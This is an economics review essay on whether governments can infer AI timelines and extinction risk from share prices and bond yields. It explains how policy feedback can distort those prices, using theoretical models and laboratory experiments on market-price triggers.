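The managers could be wrong. Wachter and Wachter mention the fibre-optic cables that telecoms companies laid in the late 1990s and could not fill. Each AI company may also be spending as though it will win the whole market, which they cannot all do. When the calculation treats each company in turn as the only survivor, the required rise in productivity ranges from a factor of 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. In Caballero's model, excessive optimism can lead to enough spending on AI equipment to change the economy permanently, so high share prices may help to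 cause the growth they seem to predict.

Even so, the paper offers one reason why bond yields might stay low while companies prepare for enormous growth. In Wachter and Wachter's model, the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point, because people so unsure about future growth want safe assets. The extra return they require on shares rises by about 3 percentage points.

### AI shares as insurance against lost wages

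Investors may pay more for AI shares because they fear AI will make them poorer. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a sudden leap in AI that raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less. The household would like to insure itself by owning part of the private AI companies that gain most, but founders and early investors hold those stakes, and some of the companies do not exist yet. Listed AI shares are the closest substitute it can buy.

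After the leap, dividends are 3.2 times as large for AI shares and 1.2 times as large for other shares. The household has also lost a quarter of its consumption by then, which makes an extra dollar worth about 3.2 times as much to it at the model's level of risk aversion. It will therefore pay a high price for AI shares today.

| Chance of the leap each year | Price of AI shares per $1 of dividends | Price of other shares per $1 of dividends | Ratio |
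|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10.40 | $9.80 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | $15.50 | $11.10 | 1.4 |
| 1% | $26.50 | $13.30 | 2.0 |
| 1%, with a fifth of leaps causing extinction | $20.50 | $12.00 | 1.7 |

The insurance motive would make AI timelines look shorter than investors believe they are. Suppose AI shares trade at twice the valuation of other shares, and an official assumes that a dollar would be worth as much to investors after the leap as before. With the model's other settings unchanged, the official would infer from these prices that the leap has about a 4% chance of happening each year, when investors believe the chance is 1%. Over ten years, the official's estimate would come to 34%, compared with 10% for investors.

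Expected government policy could distort the estimate by as much again. Chen considers a tax on AI owners that funds transfers to households, with some of the money wasted. In the 1% case, a tax of about 20% would be enough to keep the household's consumption from falling. The household would then no longer need AI shares as insurance, and their price would drop from $26.50 to about $11.80 per dollar of dividends. News of the tax plan would therefore cut the share price by more than half, even though nobody had changed their mind about when AI would arrive.

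These figures come from a very simple model, in which a single household both fears for its wages and sets share prices. In reality, many of the workers with most to lose own few shares, which would weaken the insurance motive. AI agents wrote almost all of the paper from a short outline by Chen. He reports minor mathematical errors, though redoing the calculation for the 1% case gives the same prices. Chen notes that the Nasdaq, which contains many AI companies, has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but accepts that growing profits explain part of that.

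### The sell-off of autumn 2026

The PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks 30 of the largest chip companies, fell 15.4% in October 2026 and 11.7% in November, a total loss of 25.3%. According to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (Ehsan, 2026), this was the first time since 2008 that the index had dropped by more than 10% in two consecutive months. The AI Futures Project shortened its AI timelines on 10 November, during this decline.

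An official who used chip shares to measure AI timelines would have concluded that investors were moving in the opposite direction from the forecasters, but that conclusion depends on the starting date and the company. At the end of November, the index was 35.5% below its June record but 33% higher than at the start of the year. Nvidia's shares fell 25% in November, while Broadcom's fell less than 1%.

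AI shares across the market had their worst day on 5 November, two days after the midterm elections. The Nasdaq Composite was down 5.2% in midday trading, according to *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026), and the chip index fell by as much as 11.2% during the day. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) gave several reasons. Higher interest rates had made it harder for smaller data-centre companies to raise money, the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default had reached a record, and investors doubted that the enormous spending on AI would pay off. None of these reasons requires a change of view about when transformative AI will arrive, because companies that borrowed too much to build it could be ruined even if it arrived on schedule.

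The remaining reason was political. Voters had backed candidates and ballot measures to limit data centres, and investors expected construction to slow. Analysts at UBS estimated that pauses could put about 30% of the US data-centre capacity due in 2028 at risk. The analyst Dan Ives now expected growth in technology companies' capital spending to peak in 2027 instead of 2028 or 2029, as Oreskovic reported. Prices had already reacted to a possible slowdown on 14 September, when the Nasdaq dropped 147 points after AI executives called for one, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026).

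Share prices therefore already include what investors expect governments to do. If investors saw a one-in-three chance of losing all the capacity that UBS thought was at risk, they would expect 10% less capacity in 2028 and fewer chip sales. They would also expect fewer sales if AI were turning out to be less useful than they had hoped, and chip shares could fall by the same amount in both cases.

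The fall might still be a good forecast, because a shortage of data centres could delay transformative AI. But it would be a forecast of what happens after governments act. An official deciding whether to restrict data centres needs to know how soon AI would arrive without the restrictions, and might wrongly take the fall in share prices as evidence that there was no hurry.

The same problem affects Wachter and Wachter's method. If new restrictions kept spending in 2027 at its 2026 level, their formula would give a productivity factor of 2.4 instead of 2.7, even if managers were as optimistic about AI as before.

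### Reading shares and bonds together

Looking at shares alongside bond yields rules out some explanations. If the theories described so far are right, changes in what investors expect should have roughly these effects:

| What investors come to expect | Long-term real yields | AI shares compared with other shares |
|---|---|---|
| Fast growth sooner, with large profits for AI companies | Rise | Rise |
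| Fast growth sooner, with the gains going to customers | Rise | Little change or fall |
| Extinction sooner | Rise | Little change or fall |
| AI that makes many workers poorer sooner | Fall | Rise |
| Slower progress in AI | Fall | Fall |
| New limits on data centres | Fall | Fall |

November shows how badly an official could misread these prices. The ten-year real yield rose in the first half of the month. Nvidia lost a third of its value between 9 and 20 November, and by then the S&P 500 was more than 10% below its recent high. According to the table, yields rise and all shares fall, AI shares most of all, if investors become more afraid of extinction. An official could easily have found that explanation convincing, because a well-known forecasting group had just published much shorter timelines.

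But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned on 12 November over his personal conduct. When the company reinstated him on 23 November, its shares rose 31.5% in a day and the S&P 500 rose 4.7%, according to *Nvidia’s comeback bet* (Condon, 2026). The index thereby recovered more than half of its losses from the week before. Investors seem to have worried far more about who was running Nvidia, and about whether an AI bubble was bursting, than about the end of the world.

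Chip shares also move so much from day to day that a modest change in timelines would be hard to see. National Business Daily reported that the chip index was down 6.2% during trading on the day after Nvidia's jump. *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the index fell 6.4% on 4 December, a day after climbing back above 10,000.

Rental prices for AI chips reflect current supply and demand, because a customer who rents a chip for an hour pays for computing power now. They hardly depend on interest rates or profits in the 2030s. Under Wachter and Wachter's assumptions, equipment loses 25% of its value each year and investors require a 15% return, so the owner of a $30,000 chip has to earn $12,000 a year from it after running costs, or about $1.37 an hour if it is never idle. Rents above that level would encourage companies to buy more chips.

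Hourly chip rents contain little information about AI ten years from now, but they could help to distinguish between the last two rows of the table. If customers lost interest in AI, rents and chipmakers' shares would both fall. If data centres faced new limits, chipmakers would sell fewer chips and their shares would fall, but rents should rise because the chips already running would become scarcer.

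## Models of what happens when governments act on prices

Investors who sold chip shares after the midterm elections were partly guessing what governments would do. If governments consulted chip share prices before deciding, the guess and the decision would depend on each other. The feedback effect is the change in a price caused by traders expecting somebody to act on that price. Economists usually study it by looking for a rational expectations equilibrium, a state in which traders correctly predict what the government will do and the government correctly interprets the price. If the government's rule for responding to prices has no such equilibrium, traders or the government will always be making an avoidable mistake.

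### Holding a forecast at its target

In the 1990s several economists proposed that central banks use private forecasts of inflation to set policy. A bank would tighten policy when forecast inflation was above its target and loosen it when forecast inflation was below, until the two matched. The economist Scott Sumner wanted to go further and peg the price of a futures contract on consumer prices, according to *Bernanke and Woodford on Targeting the Forecast* (Woolsey 2011).

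Woodford (1994), in *Nonstandard Indicators for Monetary Policy*, needed only two equations to show what goes wrong. Let s be inflationary pressure, in percentage points above the target, which a private forecaster can see and the central bank cannot. The forecaster publishes a forecast f, and the bank lowers inflation by λ points for each point of the forecast:

inflation above target = s − λf + surprise

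f = s − λf, so f = s/(1 + λ)

The surprise is whatever nobody could have predicted. The second line holds because a competent forecaster allows for the bank's response.

Suppose the pressure is 4 points and λ is 1. The forecaster publishes 2, the bank takes off 2, and inflation ends up 2 points too high. A bank that understands the forecaster's method knows that a forecast of 2 means a pressure of 4, so it should have responded twice as strongly, with a λ of 2. But if λ were 2, the forecaster would publish 1.33, and removing the whole pressure would take a λ of 3. The ideal λ is always one higher than the λ the forecaster has allowed for, so no λ that the forecaster anticipates can remove the whole pressure.

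| Response (λ) | Forecast, and inflation left over, when the pressure is 4 points | Error in policy if the forecast is wrong by 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.1 points |
| 9 | 0.40 | 0.9 points |
| 99 | 0.04 | 9.9 points |

If the bank responds very strongly to the forecast, it nearly succeeds, but tiny errors in the forecast become huge errors in policy. Woodford says this would give the forecaster "extreme power over the economy". Perfect success is impossible because the forecast would then be zero whether the pressure was 4 points or −4, and the bank would not know which way to respond.

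Bernanke and Woodford found the same thing in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (1997), using a fuller model in which prices adjust slowly and shocks hit both supply and demand. Holding private inflation forecasts exactly at the target is typically inconsistent with any rational expectations equilibrium, and policies that come close tend to have undesirable properties.

The forecast becomes harder to read as the central bank tries to offset more of the pressure, but it becomes uninformative only when the bank tries to offset all of it. A bank that wanted to offset half of any pressure could set λ at 1. It would then read a forecast of 2 as a pressure of 4 and take off 2. To offset 90%, it would need a λ of 9.

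### Expectations that fulfil themselves

A rule can also have too many equilibria. Bernanke and Woodford found that policies based on forecasts are particularly prone to this, and Woodford had earlier shown how it can happen with bond yields. In his example, a central bank expands the money supply whenever short-term interest rates rise above longer-term ones, because that gap normally means people want to hold more money. But investors who expect a burst of inflation that later fades will create the same gap. The bank then creates money, which causes the inflation they expected, even though nothing else has changed.

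This can happen only if the bank responds strongly. With Woodford's illustrative numbers, the limit is a 4% expansion of the money supply for each percentage point of the gap. A response of that size would still leave 60% of the original fluctuations in prices. To reduce them further, the bank would have to let arbitrary changes in investors' mood move the economy.

Woodford concluded that a central bank should prefer evidence about the causes of inflation to evidence about what people expect. If it responded to the output gap (the difference between what an economy produces and what it can normally sustain), there would be one stable equilibrium, however strong the response. A count of AI chips already installed, or a new model's score on a test, has the same advantage over a bond yield, since investors' expectations of new rules don't change either one. But these measures describe the present,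 and governments would be consulting prices to learn about the future.

Bernanke and Woodford thought a central bank should rely on an explicit model of the economy but could use private forecasts as one input. They also suggested a milder version of forecast targeting, quoted by Woolsey, in which the bank publicly explains why its own forecast differs from private ones. Woolsey objects that their argument assumes all forecasters share one true model, in which case the bank could simply hire one of them. Forecasters actually disagree, and the bank should adjust its policy somewhat even to forecasts it thinks are wrong. This objection is stronger for AI than for inflation, because no government has a reliable model of how AI will develop.

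The two equations also show why past data can make a useful signal look useless. If the central bank could see s and offset it perfectly, inflation would consist only of surprises, and the data would show no relation between s and inflation. Likewise, if a government had acted well on warnings from bond yields, the record would show no disasters following high yields.

### Rescues that hide the danger

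*Self-Destroying Prophecies* (Birchler and Facchinetti, 2007) considers proposals to require bank supervisors to step in whenever investors demand a fixed premium, such as 5 percentage points, to hold a bank's debt. If rescues always succeed, such a trigger leads to the same paradox as a rescue based on share prices. Investors who expect help at 5 points never demand 5 points, so the help never comes. Supervisors dislike such rules for their own reasons. One in Switzerland told Birchler or Facchinetti, "I do not need a spring gun," meaning a gun rigged to fire when someone trips a wire.

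A gradual response avoids the paradox. Suppose everyone knows that the supervisor will halve whatever risk of failure it detects. A bank with a 6% risk will pay a premium of about 3%, because investors expect the supervisor to act. The supervisor sees 3%, infers that the risk without its help would be 6%, and halves it, as investors expected. But if the supervisor always reduced the risk to zero, or to any other fixed level, every bank would pay the same premium and the supervisor would learn nothing from it.

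An American defence research agency's 2003 plan for a futures market on events such as terrorist attacks raised the same question. The plan collapsed amid moral outrage. Birchler and Facchinetti point out that even the economists who commented on it did not ask whether a price could both predict an attack and help prevent it.

In their formal model the supervisor chooses how much effort to make, weighing its cost against the damage from a bank failure. Without fixed costs, the best choice reduces the probability of failure from π₀ to

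π = √(cπ₀)

where c is the cost of effort relative to the damage. If c is 1%, an original risk of 4% becomes 2%, a risk of 9% becomes 3%, and a risk of 16% becomes 4%. Each original risk leads to a different price, so the supervisor can work backwards from the price to the risk.

This changes if intervening does a fixed amount of harm, such as causing a public row or risking a panic. The supervisor will then leave risks below some threshold alone and cut larger ones sharply. If the fixed harm is also 1% of the damage, the threshold in the model is 4%, and any market-implied risk between 2% and 4% has two possible meanings. A reading of 3%, for example, could mean a risk of 3% that the supervisor will ignore, or a risk of 9% that investors expect it to cut to 3%.

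### One price for two conditions

Many of the most drastic AI policies are also all-or-nothing, such as a ban on training models above a certain size. Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2009) analyse decisions of this kind in *Market-Based Corrective Actions*. In their model, an authority wants to take a corrective action, which improves a company's prospects, if those prospects are bad enough to justify the cost. Traders know the company's condition exactly. The authority sees the share price and has its own estimate of the company's condition, whose error has a known limit.

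An invented AI example, not taken from any of these papers, shows the difficulty. Suppose a chip index stands at 100 + 10s, where s is the pace of AI progress on some agreed scale. The government wants to impose rules if s is above 5, and the rules would cut the index by 30. When the pace is 3, the index is 130. When the pace is 6, the index would be 160 without the rules, but traders expect them, so it is again 130. An official who sees 130 cannot tell from the index whether AI is progressing slowly or fast enough that traders expect the rules. The same is true of any reading between 120 and 150, which could come from a pace below the threshold or from one 3 units faster.

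The index would be useless as an automatic trigger near the threshold. Suppose the government promises to impose rules whenever the index rises above 150. At a pace of 6, traders will push the index to 160 if they expect no rules, which triggers the rules, but will hold it at 130 if they expect rules, which doesn't trigger them. Either way, their expectation turns out to be wrong, and the same is true at any pace above 5 and up to 8. Above 8, the index exceeds 150 even after traders have allowed for the rules, so the rules take effect as expected.

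Suppose the official also has a team of testers whose estimate of the pace is never wrong by more than 1 unit. If they report 5.4, the true pace is between 4.4 and 6.4, which could be above or below 5. An index of 130 doesn't settle the question by itself either, because it allows a pace of 3 or 6. But the testers' report rules out 3, so the pace must be 6. If their estimates could be wrong by 2 units, however, a report of 4.5 would be consistent with both 3 and 6.

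Bond and colleagues prove that the limit is half the distance between the two conditions, here 1.5 units. If the authority's error can exceed that, there is no equilibrium in which it acts exactly when it wants to. If its information is even poorer, there is no equilibrium at all. They suggest that trade in a real market would then break down, because dealers would refuse to quote prices at which they expected to lose money.

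When information is neither good nor poor, the model has several equilibria. If investors believe that a supervisor might rescue a bank that is slightly too healthy to need it, the bank's shares rise towards the price of a bank that does need rescuing. The two banks become harder to tell apart, and the supervisor sometimes rescues the wrong one. In the main version of the model, watching share prices can therefore lead to too many interventions, whereas watching debt prices can lead to too few. Watching both removes the equilibria with these mistakes, but it cannot make up for poor information.

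Some evidence from banking fits this account. A 2001 study by Robert DeYoung, Mark Flannery and others found that the debt of troubled American banks rose in price after official examinations produced unexpectedly bad results. Investors apparently cared more about the intervention that would follow than about the bad news itself. Bond and colleagues cite this study, as do Birchler and Facchinetti.

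The assumption that traders know the true condition is generous for AI. If nobody knows the pace of progress, s must represent what investors collectively believe, and officials could at best recover that belief. When Bond and colleagues gave both traders and the authority imperfect information, they could prove only that there is still no equilibrium if the authority has no information of its own, and that there is one close to the authority's ideal if both sides are well informed.

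### Actions that leave the signal clear

None of this happens if the action pushes the price further in the direction it was already going, as when a regulator wipes out a failing bank's shareholders. Bond and colleagues show that each condition then still has its own price, so the authority can learn everything it needs from the price, however poor its own information. In the chip example, a government might respond to a pace above 5 by buying chips for a national programme, which raises the index by 30. The index would then be at most 150 if the pace was 5 or less and above 180 otherwise.

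When the action does pull the price back, a market on whether the government will act can help the official interpret the price. Suppose traders can also buy a contract that pays $1 if the government imposes the rules. If the index is at 130, a contract price near zero means that the pace is 3, and a contract price near $1 means that it is 6. In the model, this works even if the official has no other information. The contract requires an action that outsiders can verify. Bond and colleagues note that futures on the Federal Reserve's policy rate already serve this purpose for monetary policy.

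Birchler and Facchinetti propose a security whose price would not respond to intervention. If a supervisor cut a bank's risk of failure from 10% to 5%, it would also cut the promised payment from $1 to about 95 cents. The security would be worth 90 cents on average either way, so its price would reveal the original risk. To make a Treasury bond's price similarly unresponsive to AI policy, the government would have to repay investors less whenever its policy made the world safer, and investors would call that a default.

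Announcing a rule in advance is of limited help because an authority that commits to acting on the price alone needs a different price for every condition, which forces it to depart from the policy it prefers. In the chip example, the government could raise the chance of new rules steadily from zero at an index of 140 to certainty at 150. The index would then be 140 at a pace of 4, 145 at a pace of 6 and 150 at a pace of 8, so an official could read the pace from the index without any testers. But the chance of rules would be only even at a pace of 6, where the government is sure it wants them, and above zero at 4.5, where it does not want them. According to Bond and colleagues, such departures must cover a range at least as wide as the effect of the action, which is 3 units here.

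### A bond yield that warns of extinction

The same reasoning applies to the effect of AI on bond yields. This second invented example uses the earlier formula for how much an extreme outcome adds to a yield. Suppose investors see a 20% chance that AI will cause human extinction within thirty years, which adds 74 basis points to the thirty-year yield. The government has a policy that would halve the risk, and at 10% the addition would be 35 basis points. Assume officials can measure this addition separately from everything else that moves yields.

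A rule that the government acts whenever the addition exceeds 50 basis points has no consistent outcome. If investors expect the government to act, they demand only 35 basis points, so it doesn't act. If they expect it to do nothing, they demand 74, so it acts. The same problem arises for any risk between about 14% and 28%. Below that range, the addition never reaches 50. Above it, the addition stays over 50 even when investors expect the policy to halve the risk, so the rule works, but only once the risk is twice the level at which it was supposed to trigger action.

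Suppose instead that the chance of government action rises linearly with the yield, from zero at 35 basis points to 100% at 74. For a risk of 20%, the yield settles at about 54 basis points, where investors' expectations match the government's behaviour.

| Risk of extinction within 30 years if the government does nothing | Addition to the yield if the government never acts | Addition to the yield under the gradual rule | Chance that the government acts |
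|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35 basis points | 35 basis points | 0% |
| 20% | 74 basis points | 54 basis points | 50% |
| 30% | 119 basis points | 66 basis points | 80% |
| 40% | 170 basis points | 74 basis points | 100% |

The yield still rises with the risk, so an official who knew the rule could use this table to infer the risk from the yield. An addition of 66 would mean a risk of 30%, but an official who forgot that investors had allowed for the policy would infer only 18%.

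Compression matters because real measurements have errors. Under the gradual rule, an increase in the risk from 20% to 30% adds 12 basis points to the yield instead of 45. Suppose officials' estimate of how much of the yield is due to AI could be wrong by 10 basis points either way. If the government never acted, an estimate of 74 basis points would put the risk between 17% and 22%. Under the gradual rule, an estimate of 54 would put it between 14% and 28%. A real estimate is unlikely to be that accurate, given how far yields move for reasons that nobody can establish. Officials could still infer the risk from the yield in principle, but the noise in actual bond markets would probably prevent it.

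A government might also respond to short timelines by racing to build transformative AI first, which could increase the danger. Suppose a race would raise the risk from 12% to 18%, and the government will start one if investors add more than 50 basis points to the yield because of the risk. If investors expect no race, they add 43 basis points, and the government doesn't start one. If they expect a race, they add 66, and the government starts it. Investors' expectations are correct in both cases, as with Woodford's self-fulfilling inflation, and the state of AI doesn't determine which outcome occurs.

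### Why traders might reveal less

In these examples traders already know the facts, and the only question is whether the price reveals them. Bond and Goldstein (2011), in *Government intervention and information aggregation by prices*, ask whether the facts would get into the price in the first place. In their model, each trader has a small, imperfect piece of information about a company and dislikes risk. Other people buy and sell for unrelated reasons, which adds noise to the price. Price informativeness, or how much an observer can learn from the price about the company's true condition, therefore depends on how heavily the informed traders bet on their information.

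The government in this model supports weak companies and takes money from strong ones, by an amount that varies smoothly with its estimate of their condition. Because there is no threshold for intervention, a threshold can't cause two different conditions to have the same price. The government bases its estimate on the share price and its own private information, and the weight it gives each affects how much risk traders face.

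A trader who buys chip shares because she has heard about large orders for data centres might be wrong. If officials tighten rules when their own tests show rapid progress and relax them when progress is slow, she gains less if she is right and loses less if she is wrong. Her bet becomes safer, so she makes a bigger one, and the price reflects more of what she knows. If officials look only at the share price, her remaining risk is the same as if they did nothing, because she can already see the price and knows how they will respond to it.

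Rearranging Bond and Goldstein's formula gives price informativeness relative to a market without any intervention:

R = (1 − m)V / [(1 − m)²V + m²N]

Here m is the share of any change in the company's condition that the government offsets using its own information, V is the variance of what the trader still does not know about the company, and N is the variance of the error in the government's information. The numerator contains (1 − m) because the trader's knowledge is worth less when the government offsets part of what she has discovered. The denominator contains (1 − m)² because her risk shrinks faster than the value of her knowledge. The last term is the new risk that the government will make a mistake.

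Suppose V and N are equal. If a government wants to offset 30% of any change and gives its own information half the weight, m is 15%. The price then responds 14% more strongly to real information, relative to noise, than it would without any policy. If the government relies entirely on the price instead, m falls to zero and the gain disappears. But at an m of 60%, traders are so wary of the government's own mistakes that the price responds 23% less. Bond and Goldstein's simulations suggest that relying on prices makes them less informative at least up to an offset of 30%, and often well beyond.

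A government can therefore learn more from a price by promising to give it slightly less weight than seems best. Shifting a little of that weight to the government's own information barely reduces accuracy, and the improvement in the price more than makes up for the loss. The promise is hard to keep because outsiders can't see how the official weighs the evidence. Bond and Goldstein suggest appointing an official who is overconfident in their own judgement. Ignoring the price altogether would be pointless, because the only reason to improve it is to learn from it.

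A government's own research is therefore worth more than it appears. Better testing of AI systems would improve decisions directly, and it would also make share prices more informative, because officials would rely on them less. A government that closed its testing programme because the market provided the same information for free would make that information worse.

### What officials should disclose

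The models disagree about the effect of an authority publishing its estimate before trading starts. In Bond and colleagues' model, publication removes the equilibria in which the authority intervenes by mistake, because investors then know what it will do. But in Bond and Goldstein's model, publication makes the price less informative. The trader in chip shares would know the officials' test results before she bet, so their policy would no longer protect her against bad surprises.

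The models disagree because they make different assumptions about traders. Disclosure can discourage trading if each trader has only a fragment of the information and must take a risk to use it, but not if traders already know everything and will trade on it regardless. The first assumption seems closer to AI, where each investor has only a few clues. Morris and Shin (2005) see a similar dilemma for central banks, which both guide market prices and try to learn from them. The dilemma would disappear only if the central bank were omniscient.

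Officials can still disclose their policy goals, such as how weak a company must be before it receives support. Bond and Goldstein find that this makes prices more informative, because it removes uncertainty about the goal, which traders have no information on, and leaves only the risk they know something about. For AI, a government might announce how dangerous a system would have to be before it imposed restrictions, while temporarily withholding its latest test results. Withholding them could conflict with the public's interest in knowing about dangerous systems, which the model leaves out.

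These results reverse when policy makes good news better and bad news worse, as when a regulator closes weak banks and eases the rules for strong ones. If the government acts on its own information, it adds to traders' risk. Following the price instead removes that added risk, so traders bet more and the price becomes more informative. This is an argument for a clear rule based on market prices in such cases. Government support that increased as AI companies' prospects improved would fit this case, but restrictions on fast progress would not.

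### When use destroys the signal

A government can still infer the danger from a price if the price rises with the danger after investors have allowed for the government's likely response. In the chip example, each extra unit of pace adds 10 points to the index, and the rules lower it by 30. The probability of rules must rise by less than one third per unit, so the government has to spread its response over more than 3 units. A ban that lowered the index by 60 points would require more than 6. Drastic policies, which a government would most like to time well, therefore require the most gradual response to the price. A rule to act at a set threshold doesn't spread the response, so it fails near the threshold whenever the action lowers the price.

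Birchler and Facchinetti give the example of a job applicant who turns down a company because its share price has fallen. Her decision is too minor to affect the price, so she can safely learn from it. A small country whose laws don't affect AI development worldwide could use American bond yields in the same way. A large country could too, if it used them only to decide how many AI testers to hire or when to prepare for unemployment, and if investors did not expect those steps to change growth or the risk of extinction by much.

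A government's own information can make a price usable as a guide to a drastic policy, even when the price alone would be too ambiguous. With the ban that took 60 points off the index, each ambiguous reading would fit two conditions 6 units apart, so the government's testers could tell them apart even if their estimates were off by almost 3 units. The testers would need to be accurate to within a quarter of a unit if a mild rule took off only 5 points, because the two conditions would then be half a unit apart. Mistakes would matter less under the mild rule, though, since the ambiguity would affect only conditions within half a unit of the threshold.

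The other constraint is that traders may profit from manipulating the price. Under the gradual rule for the chip index, each point on the index changes the chance of new rules by 10 percentage points. A chipmaker that could hold the index down by 2 points until the government decided would cut that chance by 20 percentage points, which would be worth 6 index points to everyone who owned chip shares. Woodford's forecaster could influence policy in a similar way but had no reason to misuse that influence.

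Honest traders may also earn too little from research to make it worthwhile. Without any policy, a short seller who foresaw a rise in the risk of extinction from 10% to 30% could profit from a 22% fall in the price of a thirty-year bond. Under the gradual rule for yields, the price would fall by only 9%. In Bond and Goldstein's model, traders get their information free, so the smaller profit does not discourage them. Real investors have to pay for research, and they would be less likely to do it for a 9% fall than for a 22% fall.

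## Laboratory tests of decisions tied to market prices

The feedback models assume that traders correctly predict how a government will respond to a price. Real traders may not, and researchers cannot use market data to measure how much traders' expectations distort prices, because nobody knows what a bond or a chip share would be worth if the government were certain to do nothing. In a laboratory, experimenters set the asset's true value. They can then measure the distortion by comparing the price with that value, and judge whether each decision was right.

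The closest experiments to the AI problem concern contingent capital, a kind of bank bond that converts into shares when the bank gets into trouble. Conversion reduces the bank's debts just when it would struggle to raise money. The bonds need a rule for when to convert, and a bank's accounts often reveal trouble too late. Some economists therefore proposed a price trigger, which would convert the bonds once the bank's share price fell below a set level. The first issues of these bonds used accounting measures instead, so researchers had no market record of a price trigger to study.

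### Shares with two prices or none

In *On the Design of Contingent Capital with Market Trigger* (2010), Sundaresan and Wang explained how such a trigger could leave a share with more than one equilibrium price, or with none. Suppose the bonds convert if the share price falls below $5, and conversion costs shareholders $2 a share. A share with a true value of $5.50 can trade at $5.50 if traders expect no conversion, or at $3.50 if they expect one. Either expectation would prove correct. If conversion instead gives shareholders $2 a share, a share with a true value of $3.50 has no consistent price. The same problem arises with a bank that investors expect the government to rescue. In the 2015 version of the paper, they concluded that the share has a single equilibrium price only if nobody expects conversion to transfer value between shareholders and bondholders.

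That conclusion was too strong. In *On Equilibrium When Contingent Capital Has a Market Trigger*, Pennacchi and Tchistyi (2019) found an error in the main theorem and showed that a wider range of contracts gives a single price. *Market-Triggered Contingent Capital with Incomplete Information* also finds a single equilibrium when each trader has private information about the bank, although adding public information limits which contracts work. Theorists disagree about when the problem arises, so it helps to know what people do when they face such a trigger.

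### Three ways to decide

Davis, Korenok and Prescott (2013), in *An Experimental Analysis of Contingent Capital with Market-Price Triggers*, recruited 424 students at Virginia Commonwealth University for 34 sessions. In each round, ten traders bought and sold shares for 110 seconds. The computer drew the true value of a share at random between $2 and $8 in laboratory dollars, each worth a twelfth of a real dollar. A share was worth this amount to six traders and 60 cents less to the other four, which gave them a reason to trade. The computer told each trader what a share was worth to them, but not which group they were in.

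Conversion was the right decision if the true value was below $5, and it changed the value of every share by $2. In some sessions it added $2, like a rescue, and in others it subtracted $2, like a penalty. Davis and colleagues compared three ways of deciding:

- **Automatic trigger:** the bonds converted if the median price in the round was below $5.
- **Regulator:** three other students saw the median price but not the true value, and each decided whether to convert. The computer picked one of their decisions at random to take effect. Each earned $10 of laboratory money for a correct decision.
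- **Regulator with a prediction market:** before trading shares, the traders also traded tickets that paid $1 if the regulator converted. Everyone could see the ticket price.

The price was typically within 14 to 28 cents of the true value in the opening rounds, which had no conversion. The possibility of conversion made prices much less accurate, and many decisions near the $5 threshold were wrong. The table shows the percentage of wrong decisions for four ranges of the true value.

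| Who decided, and what conversion did to a share's value | Well below $5 ($3.00 to $4.39) | Just below $5 ($4.40 to $4.99) | Just above $5 (up to $5.59) | Well above $5 (up to $6.99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic trigger, added $2 | 17% | 58% | 8% | 0% |
| Regulator, added $2 | 15% | 34% | 50% | 12% |
| Regulator with prediction market, added $2 | 3% | 8% | 50% | 0% |
| Automatic trigger, subtracted $2 | 0% | 0% | 67% | 0% |
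| Regulator, subtracted $2 | 2% | 7% | 45% | 8% |
| Regulator with prediction market, subtracted $2 | 0% | 11% | 39% | 8% |

These percentages are based on few rounds. With the automatic trigger, only twelve rounds in each version had a true value just above $5, and the 67% is eight of those twelve.

### What went wrong near the threshold

Restrictions on AI that lower a high chip index resemble a conversion that adds $2 to a low share price, because both push the price back towards normal. Under the automatic trigger, the average price error with this kind of conversion was $1.63 when the true value was just below $5. A share with a true value of $4.70 should have traded at $6.70 in anticipation of the conversion, so an error of that size would put it at $5.07. All the traders would have gained from keeping the price below $5, but each of them also wanted to buy shares that might soon be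 worth $6.70. Their bids held the price close to the trigger, and most of these rounds ended without the conversion that should have happened.

When a regulator made the decision, mistakes occurred over a wider range. A regulator who saw a price slightly above $5 could not tell whether the bank was healthy or traders had partly priced in a conversion. Bond and colleagues predicted this ambiguity for corrective actions.

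The theory was less accurate when conversion subtracted $2 from a share's value. In theory, the regulator's decision should then be easy, because weak banks' shares will trade below $3 and healthy banks' shares at $5 or more, with nothing in between. In the laboratory, traders were unsure what the regulator would do, and shares with a true value just above $5 traded 94 cents too low on average, which put prices in the range that should have been empty. Regulators apparently often converted whenever the price was below $5, and they were wrong 45% of the time when the true value was just above $5. So an action that reinforces a price movement, such as buying chips when the index is already high, may not leave the signal as clear as the theory suggests.

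The prediction market helped least where the regulator most needed it. When conversion added $2 and the true value was just below $5, tickets cost 77 cents on average, and the price error fell from $1.51 to 77 cents. But when the true value was just above $5, tickets cost 52 cents, and the regulator could learn only that traders had no idea what it would do. In Bond and colleagues' model, a prediction market solves the problem because traders correctly predict the decision.

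Some of the confusion came from the traders' own information. A trader with a value of $4.80 could not tell whether the true value was $4.80 or $5.40, so they did not know whether conversion was justified. This affected six of the ten traders when the true value was just below $5 and four when it was just above.

Davis and colleagues preferred the automatic trigger to the regulator, mainly because its mistakes were confined to a narrower range. This is an advantage if mistakes near the threshold do little harm, as when a government is almost indifferent between acting and waiting. In a later experiment, Davis and Prescott (2017) gave some regulators their own information about the bank, and others a bias against converting or the option to delay. The automatic trigger still led to fewer mistakes when conversion raised the share's value, but regulators did better when conversion lowered it,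 particularly if they had their own information. Restrictions on AI push the price back, as conversion does when it raises the share's value, so this evidence favours a fixed rule over an official's discretion. This fits the theory, in which the range of true values with no equilibrium is wider for a regulator who sees only the price than for a fixed rule.

### Traders paid to move the price

The traders in these experiments cared about the regulator's decision only because it changed the value of their shares. But a chipmaker might accept trading losses to mislead officials and avoid new rules. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) reviews the early experiments on this kind of manipulation, which were reassuring. In 2006, Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter paid some traders a bonus that rose with the median price. The other traders knew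 which way the manipulators wanted to push the price and allowed for it, so the attempts failed.

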